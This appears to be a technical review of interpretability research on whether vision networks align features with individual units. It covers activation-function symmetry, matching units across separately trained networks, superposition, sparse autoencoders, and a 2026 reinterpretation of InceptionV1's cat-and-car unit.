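The Spotlight Resonance Method measures which of these happens. It takes two of the special directions and rotates a vector, the spotlight, through a full circle in the plane they span. At each angle θ, it counts the activation vectors that point within a fixed cone around the spotlight:

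f(θ) = (number of activation vectors d with d̂ · s(θ) ≥ ε) / (number of all activation vectors)

Here d̂ is the activation vector scaled to length one, s(θ) is the spotlight, and ε sets the width of the cone. With ε = 0.9, the cone includes everything within about 26 degrees of the spotlight. Suppose half of a two-unit layer's activation vectors point along one special direction and half along another at right angles. The fraction of vectors inside the cone is then 0.5 when the spotlight points along either direction and zero halfway between them. Vectors spread evenly over all directions would give a flat curve, and vectors clustered halfway between the special directions would give peaks there, a pattern Bird calls anti-alignment. Bird repeats the measurement for every pair of special directions and compares the curves with those of the untrained network.

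The networks were small autoencoders for MNIST digits and CIFAR photographs. In the main example, the measured layer had 24 units, and the activation function had 48 special directions: 24 rotated axes and their opposites. Before training, few activation vectors fell inside the cone at any angle. After training, the fraction inside peaked regularly as the cone lined up with the special directions. In some planes, the activation vectors for about 90% of the test images fell inside the cone at the peak. In a similar network with ten units, Bird also ran the measurement with random directions and with the unit axes, and neither produced the regular peaks seen with the rotated directions.

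Bird ruled out many alternative explanations. The networks had no normalisation and were trained by ordinary gradient descent with momentum. In the main example, no activation function came before the measured layer, so the clustering couldn't be a direct result of tanh limiting the values. The experiment therefore shows that an activation function can determine which axes a layer's activations favour.

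The activation function singles out the unit axes, but activations may not always settle on them. When Bird used one more special direction than there were units, spaced evenly, the activations of the small networks clustered between the special directions, but those of the larger networks aligned with them. With many more special directions than units, both outcomes occurred. Bird suggests that clustering between the special directions may allow more distinct codes. Ten ordinary axes have 20 directions, counting positive and negative separately, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 directions lie midway between them. Using these midway directions creates more interference.

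The results are also hard to explain by a pressure to keep activity low. Tanh produces negative values as readily as positive ones, so a unit that mixes features needs no added constant. If both lines of work are right, an activation function can produce alignment in more than one way.

The result may not apply to image classifiers, because the autoencoders were fully connected rather than convolutional and used tanh rather than ReLU. The method also measures where activation vectors cluster, not what they represent. Bird found special directions whose activity varied with recognisable content, including several that seemed to track the amount of sky or water in a photograph, but chose these examples by hand and describes their interpretation as subjective.

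### Other operations that act on each unit separately

Several other parts of a network treat the unit axes differently from rotated ones. Bird suggests that these parts may favour different axes and that their combined effect could explain why alignment is often imperfect, but does not test this. The autoencoders contained none of the operations discussed below, so none of these operations is necessary for alignment, though they could still strengthen or weaken it in a convolutional classifier.

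Adaptive optimisers adjust each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's own gradient, the rate at which the error changes with the weight. Suppose the gradient for the weights from one input to two units is (3, 4). Plain gradient descent moves along (3, 4) whichever axes describe the units. Adam, a common adaptive optimiser, takes a first step of about the same size for each weight, so it moves along (1, 1). On rotated axes where the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam would move along the first axis only, which is the original (3, 4) direction. Adam's path therefore depends on the unit axes. Neither Bird nor Godfrey and colleagues compared adaptive with plain optimisers, and the modified ResNet-50 was trained with plain gradient descent and momentum, so its results don't show what effect an adaptive optimiser has.

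Batch normalisation is also tied to the unit axes, because it divides each unit's values by that unit's own standard deviation. Godfrey and colleagues show that it gives a ReLU network extra freedom to rescale units but not to rotate them. This counts against a literal reading of Bau and colleagues' suggestion that batch normalisation makes rotation easy, although training could still drift towards oblique directions without an exact symmetry. Of the operations discussed here, batch normalisation has the most direct evidence from image classifiers. Bau and colleagues found fewer detectors in AlexNet with batch normalisation, the opposite of what one would expect if it caused alignment. In the modified ResNet-50, Godfrey and colleagues removed a ReLU but kept batch normalisation, and the unit axes had no measurable advantage, so batch normalisation alone was apparently not enough to produce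 one.

Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, so it also acts on the unit axes. It could work against alignment, because a feature that depends on a single unit disappears whenever that unit drops out, while a feature spread over several units partly survives. Bird left dropout out of the experiments because it may favour different axes from the activation function.

Max pooling shrinks a layer's response maps by keeping only each unit's largest value in a small neighbourhood. Suppose two neighbouring positions have the activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Max pooling gives (1, 1), and rotating that 45 degrees anticlockwise gives about (0, 1.41). Rotating first gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which max pooling turns into (0.71, 0.71). Average pooling gives about (0, 0.71) in either order, so unlike max pooling, it has no preferred axes. Training otherwise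 identical networks with each kind of pooling would isolate the effect, but neither Bird nor Godfrey and colleagues made that comparison.

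## Do separately trained networks settle on the same axes?

An activation function singles out the unit axes, but it doesn't determine which features end up on them. One way to investigate this is to train the same network twice from different random starting weights and compare the units. If training places features on single units, many units in one network should have a counterpart in the other. But if features lie along arbitrary directions that don't line up with the units, each network will mix them differently, and the units won't match even if the layers carry the same information. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) was the first paper to make this comparison in detail. Its title refers to the tendency of separately trained networks to learn largely the same representations.

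Unlike Network Dissection, the comparison needs no list of concepts, so it can include units that no word describes. But agreement doesn't prove that each unit responds to a single feature. Two networks could each contain a unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and these units would match perfectly. Disagreement doesn't rule out axis alignment either, because each network could have single units for features that the other lacks.

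### Measures that ignore the axes and measures that depend on them

To compare two layers, researchers show both networks the same images and record every unit's responses. Some similarity measures don't depend on the axes. Procrustes analysis finds the rotation or reflection that brings one network's activation vectors closest to the other's, so two layers that differ only by a rotation get a perfect score. Linear regression also allows stretching and shearing.

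Networks agree well by such measures. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found that the networks share a common set. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its measured similarity to the human brain. But a dimension in this sense can be any direction in a network's activation space, so networks could share all of these dimensions without sharing any units.

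Other measures allow only a reordering of the units, since the order is arbitrary. Permutation correlation pairs each unit of one network with a different unit of the other and averages the correlations of the pairs, using whichever pairing gives the highest average:

C = (1/n) · max over p of Σ r(i, p(i))

Here n is the number of units in each layer, p is a one-to-one pairing, and r(i, j) is the correlation between unit i of one network and unit j of the other.

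Suppose the strengths of fur and wheels vary independently and by the same amount. Network A has one unit for fur and one for wheels. Before the activation function, network B's units hold 0.6 × fur + 0.8 × wheels and −0.8 × fur + 0.6 × wheels. A rotation turns one layer into the other, so the Procrustes score is perfect. Pairing A's fur unit with B's first unit and A's wheel unit with B's second gives correlations of 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.6. Swapping the pairs gives −0.8 and 0.8, which average 0. The permutation correlation uses the better pairing, so it is only 0.6 even though the two layers contain the same information.

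*Soft Matching Distance* extends this measure to layers of different sizes by letting units split their matches. The soft-matching score is

S = max over P of Σ P(i, j) · r(i, j)

where P(i, j) is the weight of the match between units i and j, and can't be negative. The weights of each unit's matches add up to one divided by the number of units in its own layer. When the layers have the same size, the best solution is a one-to-one pairing, and the score equals the permutation correlation.

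Redundant units can lower this score. Suppose network A has one fur unit and one wheel unit, while network B has three exact copies of the fur unit and one wheel unit. Each unit in A has a weight of 1/2, and each unit in B has a weight of 1/4. A's fur unit has only enough weight to match two of the copies, so the third has to match A's wheel unit, with a correlation of zero. The score is 0.75, even though both networks have the same two features on single units.

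Semi-matching, a looser procedure, pairs every unit with its best partner, even if several units share one, and gives a perfect score in this example. But it makes wide layers look similar to almost any other layer, because they offer more candidates. *Soft Matching Distance* gives the example of a six-unit network that combines the units of two unrelated three-unit networks. Semi-matching gives each small network a perfect score against the large one, whereas soft matching gives only 0.5.

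### Units with and without a counterpart

Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet, all with nearly the same design as AlexNet and accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then correlated the units of two networks over the validation images.

Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, but many had none. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of one network's units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, and got similar results.

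One-to-one pairing and semi-matching agreed on most of the well-matched units. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggested that the networks might use different numbers of units for the same subspace. If one network uses six units to represent faces and the other uses five, one-to-one pairing has to match the sixth face unit with an almost unrelated unit.

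Li and colleagues also predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Each prediction used an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Small groups of units therefore seemed to span the same subspaces in both networks, but with different axes. In the three deeper layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty, so the experiment provides little evidence about those layers. They concluded that in the early layers, some features are held by single units and others are spread over a few.

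Superposition could also leave units without partners. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that networks with the same features get low matching scores if their units mix those features differently. A unit that holds one feature has a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with a unit that mixes it equally with two other independent features. With n features in the mixture, the correlation is 1/√n, so it falls below Li and colleagues' cut-off of 0.5 when n is more than four.

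Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Almost no unit had a counterpart in the other network that weighted the shared features similarly. When they used sparse autoencoders to separate the features, the soft-matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units but fell for those with 8, which shared fewer features. The score also rose in the deep layers of networks trained on ImageNet. These networks apparently share more features than a comparison of their units shows.

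### Trained pairs against untrained pairs

A matching score is hard to interpret without a baseline, since some units would match by chance. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) used pairs of untrained networks as their baseline in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, at up to 32 times the original width, and averaged the permutation correlation over all layers.

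The trained pairs matched less well than the untrained pairs, except at the narrowest widths. The permutation correlation barely changed as width increased. Brown and colleagues concluded that even wide networks don't converge on a unique set of axes.

This result challenged an earlier idea that wide networks might be nearly the same apart from the order of their units. The idea came from experiments in which researchers reordered one network's units to match another's and then averaged the two networks' weights. Averaging reduced accuracy less in wider networks. Brown and colleagues found the same trend without reordering, even when one of the two networks was random. They attribute much of the improvement to wide networks' tolerance of noise.

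Their next experiment tested whether a network can work with any set of axes. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, randomly rotated the first layer's values before ReLU, froze that layer, and retrained the rest. They then repeated this for each later layer in turn. Retraining didn't repair the damage, which grew with depth and was about as severe as if the frozen layers had never been trained. Rotating and freezing just one layer also increased the error significantly.

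The two findings are compatible. ReLU doesn't commute with rotation, so most axes are bad for a given set of learned features. But many combinations of features and axes may still be good, and different training runs can reach different ones.

The early layers seem to influence which combination a network reaches. Brown and colleagues copied the first blocks of a trained ConvNeXt into a second network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from new random weights. Two shared blocks were enough to raise the permutation correlation significantly. They also reduced the accuracy lost when the early layers of one network were connected directly to the later layers of the other.

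### Unit axes against rotated axes

Another baseline uses the same trained networks but randomly rotates one network's responses. This should lower the matching score if the two networks share the same axes, but not if they share only a subspace.

*Soft Matching Distance* applies this rotation test to ResNet20 and VGG16 networks trained on small photographs. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. It also fell when the two networks had different architectures or were trained on different datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

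*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) applies the test to larger networks trained on ImageNet. The two networks in each pair had the same architecture but different random starting weights. The table gives the lowest and highest permutation scores across the convolutional layers.

| Network | Unit axes | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 |
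| ResNet50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 |

The advantage of the unit axes was about 3% in one layer of ResNet50 but about 200% in one layer of ResNet18, where the original score was three times the rotated one.

The rotated scores are surprisingly high. If a layer had 64 uncorrelated units, a random rotation would leave even the best-matched units with a correlation of only about 0.3. A score of 0.74 after rotation means that a few directions dominate the layer's activity, so many units correlate regardless of which axes are used. A high matching score is weak evidence of shared axes unless it drops under rotation.

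The advantage doesn't depend on class labels. Kapoor and colleagues also tested ResNet50 networks trained on unlabelled images, and rotation lowered their average score by about 15%. Rotation made no measurable difference in vision transformers, where the vectors being compared don't pass through an activation function that acts on each unit. This fits the explanation that ReLU singles out the unit axes.

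In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to brains. They found consistent axes between people, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of input. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. It pairs each unit of the target system with its most correlated axis in the other system, then measures the pair's correlation on new stimuli. Rotating the other system's axes worsens the match. Because rotation preserves every distance between activation vectors, shared geometry can't explain the drop.

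The brain result is less specific than a match between single neurons, because brain scans measure voxels, small volumes of tissue that each contain many neurons. Two people's voxels can match even if their individual neurons don't.

Khosla and colleagues also found that matching vision networks on their original unit axes comes fairly close to the best match any rotation can achieve. The original axes have a much smaller advantage in language models, where de Varda and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.27 on those axes and 0.25 after a full rotation.

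### How much of the conflict comes from the baseline

Brown and colleagues asked whether trained networks match better than untrained ones, while Khosla and colleagues asked whether a trained network's unit axes match better than its other axes. Their answers can differ without contradiction. For instance, a trained pair might score 0.5 on its unit axes and 0.3 after rotation, while an untrained pair scores 0.6.

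Pairs of untrained networks could score well for a reason unrelated to features. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so many random filters mostly follow the overall brightness of a patch, and their responses correlate. Training makes the units more varied, so each one has fewer plausible matches. The matching score could then fall even as training brought features onto the same axes. Brown and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but rotating the untrained networks' responses would help test it.

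The choice of baseline can't explain the whole conflict, because Kapoor and colleagues also compared trained and untrained pairs and got the opposite result, with trained networks matching better on every measure, including permutation correlation. They repeated their analyses on CIFAR-100, so small photographs are probably not the reason. They also used different architectures and recorded each unit only at the centre of the image, which may explain some of the difference. Width may matter too, since Brown and colleagues' narrowest networks were the exception to their result. Varying width on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with the same measure throughout, could separate these possibilities.

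The treatment of negative correlations also affects the rotation test. ReLU units are often active together, for example on high-contrast images, so their correlations tend to be positive. A random rotation reverses the sign for about half of the new axes. Permutation correlation penalises these reversals, so part of the drop Kapoor and colleagues found may come from signs rather than features. In the fur-and-wheel example, ignoring signs raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8. Khosla and colleagues' method ignores signs when it pairs units, so their result is stronger evidence for shared axes.

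Together, the studies suggest that separately trained vision networks agree more on their unit axes than on random ones. However, many units have no close counterpart in other networks, and the runs do not all reach the same set of axes.

### Training networks towards or away from shared axes

If some axes recur because they suit the task, a network forced to avoid them should perform worse. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tested this in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), using 100 AlexNets and 80 smaller convolutional networks, all trained on CIFAR-10. They added a term to the training loss that either raised or lowered the soft-matching score between one layer and the same layer of a reference network.

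For every layer Srivastava and colleagues tested, the networks pushed towards the reference were significantly more accurate than those pushed away from it. Each comparison involved 20 networks, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. The researchers took this as support for the idea that privileged axes improve performance when a network uses activation functions such as ReLU.

However, the soft-matching score depends on which features two layers share as well as on how their axes line up. Pushing a network towards the reference may help it find useful features, while pushing it away may make it avoid them. Either effect could produce the gap in accuracy. A better control would be to push some networks towards a rotated copy of the reference's responses, which contains the same information on different axes. If those networks did worse than networks pushed towards the original, the difference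 would be due to the axes.

### Why hard tasks might force the same axes

According to the contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them are more likely to resemble each other. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns this informal idea into theorems about single units.

They distinguish two kinds of agreement between networks A and B, both measured on the values that enter the activation function. The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if weighted sums of A's values, plus constants, give B's values for every input in the task, and the conversion loses no information. They are strongly aligned if the value of each unit in A equals the value of a unit in B multiplied by a non-zero number. The rotated fur-and-wheel networks are weakly but not strongly aligned.

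The theorem covers only used units. In a ReLU layer, a unit counts as used if its input crosses zero somewhere in the data and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure the difficulty of a task by m, the smallest number of used units that layer needs for a network of the given design to reach a chosen level of error.

Suppose A and B are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, and A reaches that level of error. Then every used axis of A in the earlier layer matches a different axis of B, and

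matched share of A's axes ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in A's layer. If the task requires at least 192 used units and the layer has 256, at least 75% of the axes must match. A solution is minimal if it has few units beyond those the task requires, so that the bound is close to 100%.

The proof for ReLU relies on the function's bend at zero. When the value of a unit that A's next layer uses crosses zero, that layer's values suddenly change slope. The conversion from A to B can't remove this bend, so B's next layer must bend at the same inputs. It can bend only where one of B's own units crosses zero, so B must have a unit that is zero for the same inputs as A's unit, which makes one a multiple of the other.

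In the fur-and-wheel example, network A's next layer bends where the fur value crosses zero, while network B's next layer bends where 0.6 × fur + 0.8 × wheels crosses zero. These bends occur at different inputs, so the two networks can't stay weakly aligned after ReLU if the task uses both units. Unlike the symmetry argument for a single network, this explains why two networks would have to use the same axes.

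Yamins and Nayebi also report a result they call zippering. If two networks are minimal solutions to a hard enough task, weak alignment at the final layer alone is enough for alignment to spread back through all the earlier layers, where the axes match too. Yamins and Nayebi infer that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable.

Ordinary image classifiers don't meet the exact conditions. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that two real networks are almost never exactly weakly aligned, so they also prove approximate versions of their results, showing that if two networks are weakly aligned up to a small error, many of their axes must still match approximately. But it is hard to tell how much these results guarantee for a real classifier, because m depends on every network that could solve the task, not just the trained one.

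Kapoor and colleagues raise a different objection to the contravariance principle. In their networks, most of the Procrustes alignment appeared during the first pass through ImageNet, long before accuracy peaked. They attribute it mainly to the images and the architecture rather than to the final solution. This counts against the principle as an explanation of why networks come to share a geometry. But Procrustes alignment doesn't depend on the axes, so the result doesn't show when individual units came to match. The theorem also describes networks that have already solved the task, not how they change during training.

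Redundant units weaken the theorem's guarantee because they add to d but not to m. If every unit in the 256-unit layer had an exact copy, d would be 512 and the bound would fall from 75% to 37.5%. The bound also falls as a network gets wider while its task stays the same. This could help explain why Brown and colleagues found poor matches in wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, although a weak guarantee doesn't mean the axes will disagree.

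Yamins and Nayebi count a set of exact copies as a single axis, so the theorem doesn't determine how many units share each axis. If one network has three fur units and one wheel unit, and another has one fur unit and three wheel units, they have the same two axes but a permutation correlation of only 0.5. Units that are similar but not identical count as separate axes, because each crosses zero at slightly different inputs. If the task uses them and the two networks are exactly weakly aligned, the second network must reproduce each one.

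## Features spread over several units

The rotation tests and the comparisons between networks are both compatible with some features being represented by mixtures of a few units. Researchers have searched for these mixtures using labelled concepts and using methods that learn directions from the activations alone. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped describe the best-known example of a mixed unit reopened the debate by arguing that he and his colleagues had misinterpreted it.

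### Three features in two ReLU units

The earlier example of superposition, with three features 120 degrees apart, needs negative values, which a ReLU unit can't output. Superposition also works without them. Suppose a layer has two ReLU units with values a and b, and each of three features is either absent or present at strength 1. Feathers add (1, 0) to the activation vector, wheels add (0, 1), and lettering adds (1, 1). Both units look polysemantic, since the first responds to feathers and lettering and the second to wheels and lettering. Three units in the next layer can still separate the features:

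feathers = ReLU(a − b)

wheels = ReLU(b − a)

lettering = ReLU(a + b − 1)

| Features present | Activation vector | Feathers readout | Wheels readout | Lettering readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lettering | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feathers and wheels | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feathers and lettering | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wheels and lettering | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
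| All three | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The readouts are exact when only one feature is present, but interference makes them wrong when features occur together. An image with feathers and wheels produces the same activation vector as an image with lettering, so the next layer's readouts indicate lettering instead of feathers and wheels.

How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is present in a fraction p of images, independently of the others, the total squared error of the three readouts averages 5p² + p³. A layer that gave feathers and wheels a unit each and ignored lettering would have an average error of p, because it would miss lettering whenever it appeared. When each feature appears in 1% of images, superposition has an error of about 0.0005, compared with 0.01 for ignoring lettering. When each appears in 30% of images, superposition is worse, with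 an error of 0.48 compared with 0.30. The two errors are equal when each feature appears in about 19% of images.

In this example, the vector (1, 1) stands for lettering only because a unit in the next layer responds to that combination. Otherwise, it would just be two units that happen to be active together. A search for such features in a trained network should therefore also look for units in the next layer that respond to the combination.

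### Predicting a concept from one unit or from many

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much better a weighted combination of units predicts a labelled concept than the best single unit does. They worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and took their concepts from Broden, the labelled image dataset used in Network Dissection.

One of their tasks was segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to a concept. They turned each unit's response map into ones and zeros with Network Dissection's activation threshold, then learned a weight for every unit in the layer and computed

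M = σ(Σ w(k) · B(k))

where B(k) is the map of ones and zeros for unit k, w(k) is its weight, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A pixel counts as part of the concept if M is above ½ there. Using a single unit amounts to setting all the other weights to zero. Fong and Vedaldi chose the best unit and learned the weights on one set of images, then computed the IoU on another. Their other task was classification, where a weighted sum of the units' average activations had to predict whether a concept appeared anywhere in the image.

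In the first layer, the weighted combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in segmentation and 87.8% in classification. In the fifth layer, the figures were 75.7% and 88.1%. Most of the concepts for which the single unit did better had very few training images or covered less than 1% of the image, which made the weights hard to learn. Using the combination instead of the best single unit improved performance two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them, so Fong and Vedaldi suggest that networks trained without labels spread these concepts over more units.

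The best single unit also missed many images completely. For dogs and trains, its IoU on individual images was often zero because none of its activations passed the threshold. These misses are hard to see in the standard IoU, which pools pixels from all images, and even harder to see in rows of top images.

Most of the gain came from fairly small groups of units. Fong and Vedaldi kept only the fifth-layer units with the largest weights and learned new weights for those. Of the layer's 256 units, segmentation performed best with 8 for materials and object parts and 16 for whole objects, but needed 128 for colours. In classification, performance on most kinds of concept stopped improving by 50 units. Units that matched a concept well on their own also tended to get large positive weights, and in the fifth layer this correlation was significant for 82% of the concepts. Both results fit partial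 alignment better than features spread over the whole layer.

However, a combination of units can score higher than any single unit even if all features lie exactly on the unit axes. Suppose a dog covers 1,000 pixels, one unit marks 300 of them on its head, and another marks 500 on its body. If neither unit marks anything outside the dog, their IoUs are 0.3 and 0.5, and their combination's is 0.8. In this case, "dog" covers two features, each with its own unit. Conversely, unit 66 in the fifth layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it helps to predict three of Broden's concepts, but it may represent a single feature that Broden doesn't list.

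### Directions learned from InceptionV1's activations

Sparse autoencoders avoid this dependence on labels because they learn directions from the activation vectors themselves. Each activation vector x is rewritten as

x ≈ b + Σ f(i) · d(i)

where b is a constant vector, the d(i) are the directions in the dictionary, and f(i) is the strength of direction i in this particular vector. Training penalises the reconstruction error and also the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero.

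*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes sparse autoencoders that Gorton trained on InceptionV1's first five layers, using about 5 billion activation vectors from ImageNet photographs. The autoencoders' dictionaries had two to eight times as many directions as the layer had units. To save computing time, Gorton used only one branch (a group of units that share a filter size) from each of the two deepest layers.

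The curve detectors were a good test case because earlier researchers had measured their responses in detail and found gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton showed the network synthetic curves of many orientations and radii. Some of the learned directions closely matched known curve units, while others responded to orientations in the gaps. A researcher who looked only at single units would have missed these directions.

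Gorton also examined a unit in the fifth layer, mixed3b, that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The sparse autoencoder split it mainly into three directions, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the double direction was a failure of the method and trained two more sparse autoencoders with stronger penalties on activation strengths. As the penalty rose, the double direction's maximum activation fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve directions grew. Another unit in mixed3b, which prefers boundaries with fur on one side, separated into a general boundary direction and one specific to fur.

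Later experiments on all branches of mixed3b together showed that many directions combine units from several branches. Even the direction most specific to the branch with 5 × 5 filters had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Gorton had expected each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best, and concluded that the original dictionaries had missed features that span branches.

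These are the clearest examples of oblique features in an image classifier, but Gorton presents them as illustrations, not a systematic count. The results also depend on the penalty, as the double-curve unit shows. A sparse autoencoder can lower its penalty by adding a direction for any common combination of units, whether or not the network uses that combination. Gorton judged the directions by the images and synthetic stimuli that excite them, not by how later layers use them.

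### What people recognise

Colin and colleagues tested whether people recognise features more easily along learned directions than along single units. They used the image-matching task from their study of 481 participants, where chance accuracy on the task is 50%. They took 80 units from ResNet50 and 80 from VGG16, and paired each unit with a learned direction. Each participant completed 40 trials with either units or learned directions.

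Colin and colleagues found the directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activation vectors as weighted sums of a few directions, with no negative numbers in the weights or directions. They preferred it to sparse autoencoders, whose directions can include negative values that a ReLU layer never produces. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activate it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that most often had the highest activation.

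| Network | Control for what the images depict | Correct for single units | Correct for learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Accuracy was higher for the learned directions than for single units by 4.7, 8.9 and 4.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±1.5 points. All three differences were statistically significant. Making the contrasting images resemble the top images in subject, as a control, widened the gap for ResNet50. Accuracy on the learned directions also rose with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38, while the trend for single units was weaker and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

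Colin and colleagues also checked whether the learned directions affect the classifier's output. They multiplied each direction's activation by the rate at which the output score changes with it, and did the same for each unit. By this measure, directions and units did not differ significantly in ResNet50, and directions mattered slightly more in VGG16. The directions are therefore easier to recognise than the units and about as influential.

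To measure how far the directions lay from single units, Colin and colleagues used a score based on the direction's weights d(j) in a layer of n units:

alignment = (√n − Σ|d(j)| / √(Σ d(j)²)) / (√n − 1)

A direction that consists of one unit scores 1, and a direction with equal weights on all units scores 0. In a layer of 256 units, equal weights on four units give (16 − 2)/15, or about 0.93, and equal weights on 100 units give 0.40. The learned directions averaged 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. A random non-negative direction, with weights drawn from the positive half of a normal distribution, would score about 0.2, so the learned directions are neither aligned with single units nor evenly spread. Part of their sparseness comes from the factorisation, which tends to set weights to zero.

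ResNet50's lower score could explain why its advantage in interpretability depends on the choice of directions. It had no advantage over VGG16 when people judged single units, but beat it by 3.6 points when they judged learned directions. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, Colin and colleagues describe ResNet50's representations as more distributed and only potentially more superposed. That caution is reasonable because the score measures mixing and doesn't count features.

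The pairing procedure limits what the experiment shows about a whole layer. If a unit responds to cats and cars, ten directions learned from its top images can separate the two, and the one that Colin and colleagues keep may respond only to cats. The experiment therefore shows that there is often a more recognisable direction near a unit, but not that most of the layer's features lie between the axes. Colin and colleagues leave dictionaries for whole layers to future research. Their inspection also suggested that the control removed only part of the semantic confound.

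*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's units with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than the units. Since principal components are a rotation of the unit axes, this is further evidence that a well-chosen rotation can do better than the units, even though a random one does worse.

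### The cat-and-car unit reread as a V-shape detector

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 essay that presented unit 55 of InceptionV1's mixed4e layer as a mixture of cats and cars. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the main evidence for superposition in vision networks was a mistake. He calls this later essay an informal working hypothesis.

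Cammarata looked again at the images that excite the cat-and-car unit and proposed that they share a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. The unit's other responses support this. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, V-shaped flames and fox faces also excite it, and rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the unit responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

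The V-shape description makes predictions that the old labels don't. "Cat faces and car fronts" gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table, and "animal faces and car fronts" wrongly predicts a response to the dobermann. But the V-shape description doesn't explain the cat legs, whiskers and shiny bonnets that Olah and colleagues gave as evidence for a mixture, since a pure V-shape detector would need none of them. Cammarata qualified the claim in a revision of 30 October, reported in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. He now says that the unit does detect cats and cars and that the V shape is what they have in common.

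In a passage quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi, Cammarata counts more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, so he doesn't consider the unit an exception. He looks for such descriptions by trying to explain a unit without listing groups of nouns. He thinks the term "polysemantic" often reflects the observer's lack of a good explanation more than a property of the unit.

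### The car-to-dog circuit reread as composition

The other main evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 was a circuit, a set of units and the weights between them. In this one, a unit that detects cars feeds into several units in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. In 2020 Cammarata and his colleagues took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature across the dog units, where later units could recover it.

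That account requires a later unit that uses the combination, as the lettering unit does in the earlier example. Cammarata now says that no later unit does this. He treats the connections as ordinary composition, in which each layer builds new features from those in the layer before. For example, a unit that detects left-facing objects would need input from detectors of left-facing cars and left-facing dogs. If most of its top images were dogs, it would look like a dog unit with a stray car connection. Cammarata also says that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the kind that superposition predicts.

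Without a reader, one well-known example no longer counts, but this isn't evidence for or against Gorton's curve directions. A reader could also consist of several later units, which would be harder to find or rule out than a single unit with the right weights.

### How a unit's range might grow

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation. A unit first responds to one kind of stimulus, then during training comes to respond to stimuli that resemble it, and then to stimuli that resemble those. His clearest example is from a language model, where a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the trained unit would find the first and last of these unrelated. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and tracked the units that were hardest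 to interpret. He reports that they had spread to reasonable, neighbouring stimuli.

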